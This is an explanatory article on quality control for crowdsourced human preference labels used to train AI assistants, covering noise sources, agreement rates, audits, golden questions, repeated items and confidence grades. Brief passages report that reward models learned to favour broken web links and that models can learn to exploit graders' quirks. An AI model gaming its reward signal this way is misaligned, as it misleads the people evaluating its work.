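# Quality control for crowdsourced human preference labels used to train AI assistants

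## How preference labels are made and what makes one good

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use these labels as part of training and to compare versions of an assistant. Many labels come from crowd workers, whom companies recruit through online platforms and pay to do small judgement tasks. Others come from hired professionals or ordinary users. Some labels are careless, mistaken or close to arbitrary. Quality control means trying to prevent bad labels, or to find them before a model is trained on them.

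Developers need labels because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A computer can check whether a sum is right or a program runs, but no such check exists for an engaging story or tactful advice. People can also tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one themselves, as Lambert points out in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

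### From a worker's choice to a trained model

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, described its early procedure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). A crowd worker typed a message to the model, such as a question or a request for help, and saw two answers. The worker picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation included about four of these choices. For a separate dataset, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful of the two answers.

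Labeling interfaces differ in what they record besides which answer is better. Some use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and others use an eight-point scale with no tie. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, used six grades, from "much better" in one direction to "much better" in the other, and a separate option for pairs in which neither answer was valid. Three to five people judged each pair, and each wrote a sentence or two of justification. The grade records how strongly a person prefers one answer, but developers often discard it before training and keep only which answer won. Developers also collect labels from their assistants' users. ChatGPT, for example, has shown people two answers side by side and asked which they prefer. According to Lambert, whether such choices are used for training or only for evaluation depends on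 the product.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard uses of the labelled pairs. A developer can train a reward model, a second model that learns from the labels to score any answer, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Or the developer can adjust the assistant directly on the pairs, a method known as direct preference optimisation.

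A formula has to connect scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

The probability that A is preferred over B depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when A's score is 1 higher. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, a gap of 2, the formula gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 88%.

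Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from workers' choices. The reward model begins with poor scores. For each label, the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the worker's actual choice, and adjusts the scores to reduce it. Suppose response A already scores 2 points higher than response B. If a worker picks A, the penalty is 0.13 and the adjustment is small. If the worker picks B instead, the penalty is 2.13 and the adjustment is about seven times as large in the other direction, so one wrong label on a clear pair cancels roughly seven right ones.

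The formula doesn't distinguish error from taste, though. If 12% of labels favour B, the gap ends up at 2 whether those workers misread the answers or actually preferred B.

### Three causes of a bad label

Some workers don't try on every pair. Liu and colleagues model such a worker as reading and judging some pairs and picking at random on the rest, and they call the share that gets real attention the commitment level, η. They don't assume bad intentions, since workers may pick at random because they are exhausted or want to save effort when nobody is checking. Random labels shrink the gap between the scores of two responses without reversing their order. In the pair above, careful people would choose A 88% of the time. If workers pick at random on one pair in five, A wins 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 80% of the time, and a reward model that fits those labels ends up with a gap of about 1.4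 instead of 2.

Other workers try and cannot tell, and their errors may all point the same way. Anthropic instructed its workers that lying is not helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. As *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* records, they often preferred answers with web links that did not work. When most workers make the same mistake, the reward model gives the fake link a higher score, and the assistant learns to produce more of them. (A single click would have exposed the link, so in practice it can be hard to say whether a worker was unable to judge or unwilling to.)

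Some comparisons have no single right answer. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which had workers compare summaries of Reddit posts, includes an example. In one post, a bride-to-be whose mother had left when she was 14 dreaded shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary caught the gist of her worries but attributed to her a doubt she never stated. The other was entirely accurate but missed most of the point. Four workers chose the first and three chose the second.

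Preference labels rarely come with the worker's reason for choosing them. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in Anthropic's published data where a worker preferred the reply "That's a tough one." to a paragraph of sensible advice on how to study for a test. That looks like inattention or a misclick. In another pair from the same data, a user wanted help with a running routine, and both answers asked what kind the user had in mind. Any label on that pair is close to arbitrary, however careful the worker. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that some labels do not record a preference at all.

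Each cause needs a different remedy. Checks and bonuses can make people try harder, but a worker who lacks the knowledge to judge a piece of code needs to be trained or replaced. When a question has no single answer, pressing workers to agree discards information about what people want. Label noise usually means the share of labels that differ from what a careful and competent judge would give. That definition works well for lack of effort and lack of knowledge, but it doesn't make sense when careful and competent judges differ.

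### Four yardsticks, and what each one misses

The most obvious way to test a label is to compare it with an expert's answer or a known truth. In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers made the same choices as workers at the labelling company Scale AI 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, compared with 25% expected from guessing. But experts may also disagree with each other. In the 2020 summary project, researchers agreed with workers 77% of the time and with each other only 73%. The researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed, which suggests that much of their disagreement came from points one of them had overlooked, though people also tend to converge when they talk.

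A measure of correctness, where one exists, covers only part of what makes one answer better than another. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared 96 pairs of answers and called 39 of them equally good. They preferred the answer with the higher correctness score in 41 of the other 57 pairs, or 72%. An AI judge assigned the scores, and with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from 59% to 82%.

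Inter-annotator agreement is the rate at which different workers give the same label to the same pair. It can be measured without expert labels or known correct answers. Researchers report it either as a plain percentage or as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. With two equally popular options, 73% agreement is a kappa of 0.46. Workers who all miss the same problem can agree perfectly on the wrong label, as with the dead links. Careful workers can also disagree often because their preferences differ. If 70% of people sincerely prefer A and 30% sincerely prefer B, two careful workers will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

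Filtering also inflates the agreement figure, which then describes only the labels that were kept and doesn't show how often two workers agree. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, the raw labels had a kappa of 0.489. The team then kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and excluded pairs on which people differed widely, which raised the kappa to 0.878 in the released data. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for the successor after the same kind of filtering, which they list among the reasons for the high number.

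A third option is to show a worker the same pair twice and see whether the choice stays the same. This suits personal questions, which nobody else can judge. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, and some of the answers drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" counted as a mismatch, which lowers these rates a little, and ten people are a small sample. Repetition also can't reveal a steady bias, since a worker who always picks the longer answer without reading it will be consistent.

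The last way to judge labels is by the performance of the model trained on them, which is what the developer is paying for. Liu and colleagues call this an aggregate, delayed and noisy proxy for any one worker's effort, because training mixes many people's labels, the result arrives long after the work, and dozens of different tests measure it. OpenAI's 2019 paper also warned against having the same workers label the data and then grade the model, because a model that has learned to exploit their quirks will get good grades from them.

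Measures of label quality can also conflict. In its 2020 summary project, OpenAI left out workers with poor agreement rates, and the reward model did not improve. Noisy labels can still do harm, however. Wang and colleagues trained reward models only on the most suspect fifth of Anthropic's labels, and the models were less accurate than chance. Liu and colleagues cite several studies, including a noise-injection experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which flipped or noisy labels significantly worsened the trained model.

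### How much noise researchers have measured

Papers in this field often repeat that crowd workers agree with each other only about 60 to 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues give that range and credit it to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the original figures are slightly different and now old. In 2020, OpenAI's workers labeling summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which described a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports 73% agreement among the workers who passed a screening test and produced the training data, and 77% among a second group who were not screened. This is weak evidence against treating agreement as a measure of skill. Anthropic's figure, 63%, is the lowest, but it measures agreement between its researchers and its workers, not among workers.

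Later measurements cover a wider range of tasks. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark with eleven categories of instruction, required annotators to first get at least nine of ten easy pairs right. *RMB* (2024) used university students, who judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In *TaP* (2025), people compared answers to 300 prompts and could declare a tie. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), workers who had passed two attention checks chose the more persuasive of two arguments.

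| Study | What people judged | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| *HREF* | Answers to varied instructions | 67% on average, 60 to 74% by category |
| *RMB* | Helpfulness | 70% |
| *RMB* | Harmlessness | 86% |
| *TaP* | Overall quality | close to 80% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasiveness | 56% |

Studies that report kappa have similar results. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair, and found kappas of 0.27 and 0.39. In the first dataset, preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs. For *SHARD* (2026), three experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared the helpfulness of answers to each of 50 prompts, and their kappa was 0.48.

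Agreement rates show no clear upward trend. Some of the newest figures are higher than the oldest and some are lower, and the kind of question seems to matter more than the year. Agreement also varied within a single OpenAI project in 2020, from about 65% for the least proficient workers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

Under simple assumptions, workers' accuracy can be calculated from how often they agree. Suppose every pair has a correct label, and each worker chooses it with probability q, independently of the others. Two workers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 73% implies that q is 84%, or label noise of 16%. Agreement of 67% implies noise of 21%, and 56% implies 33%. These numbers fit the literature that Liu and colleagues survey, where many datasets have more than 20% noise. However, they depend heavily on the assumption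 that a correct label exists. For persuasiveness, that assumption is surely false much of the time, and a good part of the 33% must be honest difference of opinion.

### Who does the labelling, and how little laboratories publish

When Anthropic reviewed its workers in 2022, roughly 20 people on Mechanical Turk were supplying about 80% of the data. It chose whom to keep by how well they wrote, without checking their labels. NVIDIA's 2025 dataset drew on a much larger workforce of more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, through Scale AI and the translation company Translated. Workers needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code.

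Laboratories usually buy preference labels from vendors. Lambert describes a typical small contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer expects to throw away more of the early batches, while both sides are still working out what the instructions mean.

Recruitment has since moved towards professionals. Mercor, a company that finds experts for AI developers, hires consultants, lawyers, bankers and doctors (Fortune, 2025). Rates for a civil rights attorney have reached $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Business Insider, as cited by dev.ua, reported that nearly 1,000 software engineers give feedback on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and that two of them said they were paid $280 for a task of about an hour.

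The work is less secure than the rates suggest. Josh Dzieza of The Verge spoke to dozens of these workers, and Longreads summarizes the work they described as precarious and often badly paid. According to the Chinese version of the article, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), one of them joined a project through Mercor that stopped two days later. Her managers referred only to "the client" and never told her whose model she was training. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals are on its platform each week.

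Much of this expert work is writing tests and detailed grading criteria rather than choosing between two answers, so the pay figures are a poor guide to the price of a preference label. Preference labelling continues, however. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, reproduced by ConductAtlas, says the company engages workers through "data work platforms" for "preference selection", among other tasks. The card mentions standards for the workers' welfare but doesn't say what they are. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* notes that an earlier card, for Claude 4, lists labelling services, paid contractors and consenting users among the sources of training data. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic's public summary refers to "substantial post-training" and the values it aims for.

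*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The early reports included details of how the companies chose and trained their workers. Later reports include much less of this information, or none, and it is unclear from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic reports whether human labels were used at all. Trade secrecy is one likely reason. Another is that developers now generate much of their training data with AI models, and Lambert notes that outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI labels in the latest systems.

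Little human preference data is public. Of the projects that Chalkidis surveyed, only Anthropic's from 2022 released its labels, although OpenAI had shared some from earlier work. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and a description of how its makers collected it. The largest recent public collections are NVIDIA's HelpSteer sets, the newest of which has 40,476 pairs. Outside researchers have to test their methods on releases like these, and Chalkidis cautions that nobody outside the laboratories knows how closely those releases resemble the data the laboratories use.

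## Checking workers: audits, golden questions and repeated items

A developer can test workers before hiring them, or check a sample of their labels once they have started. Both are harder with preference labels than with most data, because a label that differs from the checker's may reflect an honest difference of taste. The developer therefore has to check far more labels per worker when the comparisons are close, and the number can reach thousands.

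### Entry tests

The best-known example is OpenAI's selection of workers for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI. Candidates marked which texts were sensitive and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI's researchers compared these labels and rankings with their own. The researchers also graded candidates' written replies to delicate requests out of seven. They looked for about 75% agreement on the marking and ranking and an average writing grade of about six, but did not apply these cut-offs strictly.

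It is hard to tell how much the screening helped. The workers who passed agreed with each other slightly less often than the unscreened group did, but OpenAI had selected them for agreement with its researchers rather than with each other.

Whether workers should be tested for agreement with researchers depends on their role. The philosopher Steve Coyne, in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), argues that scoring workers against the designers' own labels treats them as stand-ins who extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. A developer who wants evidence about facts should look for expertise instead. If the workers are supposed to speak for the public, Coyne thinks they should be a random or representative sample. Testing for agreement would make the sample less representative, since it excludes people whose views differ from the designers'.

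Short tests also let many careless people through. On a test like the one for *HREF*, where passing takes nine correct answers on ten easy pairs, someone who clicks at random passes about 1% of the time. But someone who judges 80% of pairs with care and guesses on the rest will get 90% right on average, and passes 74% of the time. Candidates also know they are being tested, and may be less careful once they have the job.

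### Expert audits

A developer can check workers after hiring by having an expert label a random sample of the same pairs and counting how often the labels match. Liu and colleagues work out how informative those matches are using the commitment level η, the share of pairs a worker judges carefully rather than guessing at random. For simplicity, they treat η as the same for every pair, though real workers probably skim long, tedious pairs more often.

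Take a pair of answers, A and B. Suppose a careful worker would choose A with probability p, and the expert would choose A with probability q. They match if both choose A or both choose B, so a careful worker matches the expert with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

A coin flip matches the expert half the time, whatever the expert chose. Weighting the two cases by η and 1 − η gives

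P(match with expert) = (1 + cη) / 2, where c = 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2), averaged over the pairs

The quantity c measures how strongly careful workers and the expert tend to choose the same answer. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if every pair is a toss-up. When c is 0, careful workers and coin-flippers match the expert equally often, so auditing cannot tell them apart.

Even a moderate lean leaves very little to go on. Suppose the worker and the expert each favour the better answer 70% of the time. Then c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16. A fully careful worker matches the expert on 58% of pairs, and a worker with η = 0.8 matches on 56.4%. If P₁ and P₂ are the two match rates, the standard formula for the number of audited pairs is

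n ≈ [1.645 × (√(P₁(1 − P₁)) + √(P₂(1 − P₂))) / (P₁ − P₂)]²

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of failing the careful worker and a 5% chance of passing the other one. The result is about 10,000 pairs, which would take ten weeks for a worker who labels 1,000 a week. The expert would have to label all of them too.

The expert's own inconsistency accounts for much of this number. If the auditor knew for certain which answer most careful people prefer, c would rise to 0.4 and the number would fall to about 1,500, which is still a lot for one worker.

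Liu and colleagues also calculated a best case for real data. They estimated the preference probabilities in four datasets, mostly with reward models, and computed the smallest error any audit could achieve, even with exact knowledge of those probabilities. On three of the datasets (PKU, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), reducing the combined error to a reasonable level took between 100 and 500 audited labels. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. These figures are well below 10,000 partly because real datasets contain some clear pairs, which are the most informative in an ideal audit, and partly because the calculation assumes exact knowledge of the probabilities. No real expert has that knowledge, so actual audits will need more labels.

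They conclude that expert audits are impractical at this scale. A company that can afford to have experts check several hundred labels per worker per week could have the experts do the labelling instead, though it would then need a way to check their work.

### Golden questions and attention checks

A golden question has a known answer, and the developer mixes it in with the ordinary pairs. Golden questions are therefore an audit that uses only pairs with c close to 1. If careful workers get golden questions right 98% of the time, c is 0.96, and a worker with η = 0.8 gets 88% right. About 65 questions are enough to tell that worker from a careful one with the same error rates.

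Golden questions, which have a known answer, are hard to find because most comparisons don't have one. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose finding them with a reward model. The model predicts the probability that people would prefer one answer in a pair to the other, and the further that probability is from 50%, the more certain the prediction. The developer takes the pairs with the most certain predictions as candidates, and human experts can then remove any that look doubtful. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions. With fewer, workers can learn to recognise them and share the answers. Golden questions should also resemble the ordinary ones, because a worker who can spot them only has to be careful on those.

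To test the method, the team compared a reward model's choices with the recorded labels in six datasets. On the most certain 10% of pairs, the two matched more than 90% of the time for most of the datasets. That is encouraging, but some of the tests were easier than they sound, because the UltraFeedback labels came from GPT-4, not people, and the team kept only PKU pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. The experts' review matters because even at 95% accuracy, one golden question in twenty would have the wrong recorded answer and penalise the workers who got it right.

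Attention checks, which survey researchers have long used, are a simpler alternative that tests only whether someone is reading. The usual kind adds an instruction to an ordinary question, such as "Please select the first option". Another kind shows two identical answers to see whether the worker notices, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did in a study of how people compare AI answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgements for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other odd behaviour.

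Liu and colleagues compared attention checks with golden questions in an experiment on the recruitment platform Prolific. They asked 90 people to choose the safer of two answers to each of nine prompts. Seven prompts were ordinary, and the other two were golden questions for 45 of the participants. The other 45 saw the same two questions turned into attention checks by an added instruction to choose a particular answer. Everyone could earn a bonus of half the base pay by answering both of these questions correctly. The researchers then measured accuracy on the seven ordinary prompts.

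| Type of check | Accuracy of people who passed | Accuracy of people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

So golden questions separated good workers from bad ones somewhat better, but the evidence is thin. Each person answered only seven ordinary prompts, so one mistake changes a score by 14 percentage points, and chance alone could easily produce a four-point difference between the gaps. The ordinary prompts also had fairly obvious answers, because the team had chosen ones where a reward model gave the recorded label a probability above 90%. Accuracy would have been harder to define on closer comparisons.

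The attention checks could also conflict with the general instructions. In one, a user wanted to make an ex feel bad through social media, and the added text told participants to choose the second answer to get the bonus. That answer gave advice on how to do it, but the general instructions said to choose the safer one. A participant who read everything and put safety first would have failed.

Two questions are also too few to judge an individual. Someone who flips a coin on both passes 25% of the time, while someone with η = 0.8 passes 81% of the time, assuming careful people always get them right.

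Golden questions chosen with a reward model can also fail to catch workers who always pick the longer answer. If the model has learned to score long answers higher, the pairs it predicts most confidently will tend to be those in which one answer is much longer, so these workers would do well on the check. Developers can guard against this by including questions where the shorter answer is clearly better.

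### Repeated items

Audits of close comparisons need many labels because people differ from each other. Liu and colleagues suggest instead repeating a random sample of each worker's pairs and counting how often the worker's two labels match.

A careful worker may still change their mind, and the model uses δ to describe how often. With probability δ, the second choice has no more connection to the first than a coin flip would, and it matches by luck half the time. Careful workers therefore match themselves with probability 1 − δ/2. On a pair that the worker didn't judge with care, the two labels match half the time. Together,

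P(match with self) = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

This has the same form as the audit formula, with 1 − δ in place of c. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful worker matches on 95% of repeats and a worker with η = 0.8 matches on 86%. The developer needs about 110 repeats to tell them apart. The developer can fail anyone with ten or more mismatches out of 110, which wrongly fails 4.9% of fully careful workers and wrongly passes 4.6% of workers with η = 0.8. The repeats add 11% to the cost of labelling for a worker who labels 1,000 pairs, and they take no expert time.

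The next table applies both formulas to telling η = 1 from η = 0.8, with a 5% chance of error each way.

| Check | Assumption | Match rate, η = 1 | Match rate, η = 0.8 | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert audit | Both favour the better answer 70% of the time | 58% | 56.4% | about 10,000 |
| Expert audit | Both favour it 80% of the time | 68% | 64.4% | about 1,900 |
| Expert audit | Both favour it 90% of the time | 82% | 75.6% | about 440 |
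| Repeated items | δ = 0.4 | 80% | 74% | about 530 |
| Repeated items | δ = 0.2 | 90% | 82% | about 200 |
| Repeated items | δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | about 110 |

Repeats do better than audits whenever 1 − δ is larger than c, which Liu and colleagues expect to be the usual case. In their simulations, repeats beat even the best possible expert audit over a wide range of sample sizes. The advantage was largest on the PKU data, where many pairs contain two responses that are almost equally likely to be preferred.

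But the comparison depends on why people disagree. A 70–30 split can mean that 70% of people firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, in which case each person is consistent, δ is small, and repeats work well. It can also mean that everyone is torn and each person would choose A 70% of the time. Then a careful worker matches their own earlier label only 58% of the time, and δ is 0.84. Repeats would be no better than an audit, because 1 − δ and c would both be 0.16.

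So the value of δ matters a lot, but Liu and colleagues assume it instead of measuring it. They simulate pay with a baseline of 0.02, which means that a careful worker contradicts themselves once in every 100 repeats, and also try values up to 0.2. The 68% match rate from the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies a δ of about 0.64 if the participants were all fully careful. This estimate is rough but far above 0.02, and at that level a developer would need about 1,900 repeats per worker.

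*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reported a better result. People rated pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point. Different people's ratings agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.47 for the overall rating (1 would be perfect agreement). Repeats should work best in this situation, where people are consistent with themselves but differ from each other. However, a preference label has only two values, so a small change of mind near the middle can flip it.

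A low match rate is also ambiguous. The formula depends only on η(1 − δ), so a 68% match rate fits a careful worker facing hard choices (η = 1 and δ = 0.64) just as well as a careless worker facing easy ones (η = 0.4 and δ = 0.1). Developers can reduce this ambiguity by giving many workers the same repeated pairs and looking for those who match much less often than the rest. They can also repeat only clear pairs, although golden questions would then work about as well.

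The formula may overstate the number of repeats needed, because it assumes that a worker pays the same attention to a pair both times. If attention varied independently between the two readings, η² would replace η in the formula. The careless worker would then match on only 79% of repeats when δ is 0.1, and about 40 repeats would be enough.

The most serious weakness of repeated items is that workers can be consistent without using any judgement. A worker who always picks the longer answer will score higher than a careful colleague who sometimes reconsiders. One who always clicks on the left will also match every time, unless the developer swaps the answers round, in which case they will never match. Swapping doesn't catch workers who choose by length. Workers may also recognise a repeated pair and copy their earlier choice, so the second showing has to come well after the first. Paying a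 bonus for consistency gives workers more reason to adopt a simple rule. Repeats are best at detecting random clicking, and developers also need golden questions or a small audit to catch workers who follow a bad rule.

### Workers who use chatbots

A worker can also hand the task to an AI model. Several of the thousands of contractors who help improve OpenAI's models have been fired for using AI to do the work, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). They had used it on evaluation tasks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026), and internal rules ban ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors.

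Checks designed to catch careless workers are poorly suited to catching those who secretly use chatbots. Golden questions are selected because they are easy for a reward model, so they will probably be easy for a chatbot too. Expert audits may even favour workers who use one. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 165 US crowd workers, classifying texts from published studies, agreed with human coders less often than the coders agreed with each other, while AI models came close to the coders' level. On tasks like these, a worker who secretly used a chatbot would look better in an audit than an honest one.

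Something similar happens in survey research. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. These participants outperformed the others, in some cases by 1.5 standard deviations. But they were less consistent on questionnaire scales, which suggests consistency checks may still be of some use.

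Estimates of how common this is vary enormously:

- In 2023, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that 33 to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk had used AI to summarise medical abstracts, a tedious job that chatbots do well.
- *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory's study showed signs of AI use.
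- Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers and found that 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers had noticed AI-generated ones. Nine of their 155 respondents admitted to using AI on the survey itself.

AI agents that complete a task with nobody at the keyboard are a separate concern. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected agents in 11 to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% everywhere else, and most of them behaved like older scripted bots. Differences in quality between the platforms' human participants mattered several times more. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* is less reassuring, since between 6 and 41% of participants on seven platforms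 failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person.

The two studies used different tests, and it is unclear which is more accurate. Prolific funded the first study and built its detector. In a trial, the detector identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026), Prolific's account of its internal testing, also reports 100% accuracy. But Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not given them access to the tool. The first study also recruited people with high approval ratings, who may be more honest than average. Inattentive people could account for some of the second study's higher failure rates,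 since people working alone online may take less care than people in a laboratory.

Other methods of detection are weaker. The researchers questioned by Velutharambath and colleagues relied mostly on suspicious writing style and unusually fast completion, and only five of the 44 who had seen AI-generated answers had used automated detectors. Timing is also unreliable. One team thought response times had revealed bots in its Prolific data, but later accepted in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that the patterns did not prove bots were present.

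All of these figures come from surveys, written answers and other research tasks, and the rate for preference labels could be quite different. Detection is probably harder, because a preference label is a single click with no writing style or typing to examine. Developers can block copying and pasting, but a worker can photograph the screen. Developers can also ask for a written reason with each label, as NVIDIA did for its HelpSteer3 data. This gives them some text to inspect, but a chatbot can write that too.

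The harm this does depends on the question. If the task is to spot a factual error, a chatbot's label may be better than the worker's own. But developers also use human labels to learn what people want, and a chatbot can be a poor substitute for those. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge saw the same answers and personal information as the participants, but its predictions matched only 59.6% of their clear preferences. It also favoured answers that drew on stored personal facts much more often than the participants did.

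## Self-reported confidence: dropping or down-weighting unsure labels

Workers can also report how sure they are of each label, which takes one more click. The developer can then drop the unsure labels or give them less weight in training, without having pairs labeled again or hiring an expert. This only works if workers know which of their labels are doubtful and are willing to admit it. Even then, unsure labels are often more accurate than chance, and dropping them improves the data only if they are much less accurate than the rest.

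### Asking how sure a worker is

Most interfaces use a short list of grades. When Meta collected labels for its Llama 2 models, workers had to choose an answer and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure" (*Llama 2*, 2023). Other interfaces let people decline to choose. Arena, a public site where anyone can compare two models' answers, has offered a tie option, as Lambert shows in *Preference Data*.

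NVIDIA's team deliberately left out a tie option. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, they wanted to stop workers from avoiding a choice and make them look harder at small differences. But a worker who sees no difference has to guess. If the scale includes a grade for weak preferences, workers can at least use it for those guesses, so the developer can find them later.

A worker can also state a probability by typing a number or moving a slider. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, had people read stories by several writers, some of them AI models, and give the percentage chance that one writer was better than another, with 50% meaning they had no idea. People judged each writer as a whole, but the same question works for a single pair of answers.

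Another option is to ask which of two preferences is stronger, which avoids relying on people's different ideas of what "much better" means. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) put this question to GPT-4.1 instead of people. The model's instructions included a preference in which the request was for a poem about dogs and the rejected poem was about cats.

Preference strength differs from confidence, although developers often use one in place of the other. If two answers are identical except that one misspells the user's name, a worker can be certain that the other is better and still rate it only "slightly better". If two answers recommend different doses of a medicine, one may be much worse, but a worker with no medical training can't tell which. A filter that drops "slightly better" labels would discard the first label, which is almost certainly right, and might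 keep a guess on the second pair. Meta's lowest grade covers both workers who saw almost no difference and workers who didn't know which answer was better.

Strength of preference also matters for its own sake. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system choosing between a safe, mediocre action and one that usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. The right choice depends on how much better the good outcome is, which a probability doesn't measure. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that people can be certain a new system is better even when the improvement is too small to justify switching.

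In practice the two tend to rise together, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, because a large difference is easier to see.

### How developers have used the grades

For its 2022 data, Anthropic kept a comparison only if the worker had expressed more than the weakest available preference, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It then weighted all remaining labels equally, regardless of preference strength.

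Meta tried to make more use of them. The ordinary training penalty is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen answer's lead in score and σ(gap) is the Bradley-Terry probability of the worker's choice. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m from the gap:

penalty = −log σ(gap − m)

With a large margin, the penalty stays high until the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. If the chosen answer already leads by 2 points, a margin of 3 raises the penalty from 0.13 to 1.31, so training pushes the two scores further apart.

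Meta tested a small set of margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the strongest grade to the weakest) and a large set (3, 2, 1 and 0). The next table shows how often the resulting helpfulness reward models chose the same answer as the worker on pairs kept out of training.

| Worker's grade | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
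| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margins produced an overall gain of half a point at most. They also pushed scores towards two extremes, which can cause trouble when a developer uses those scores to train the assistant. For Llama 3, Meta removed the margin because the benefit shrank as the data grew, and filtered the labels more strictly instead. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company trained on pairs that workers had graded "better" or "significantly better" and discarded those with the two lower grades.

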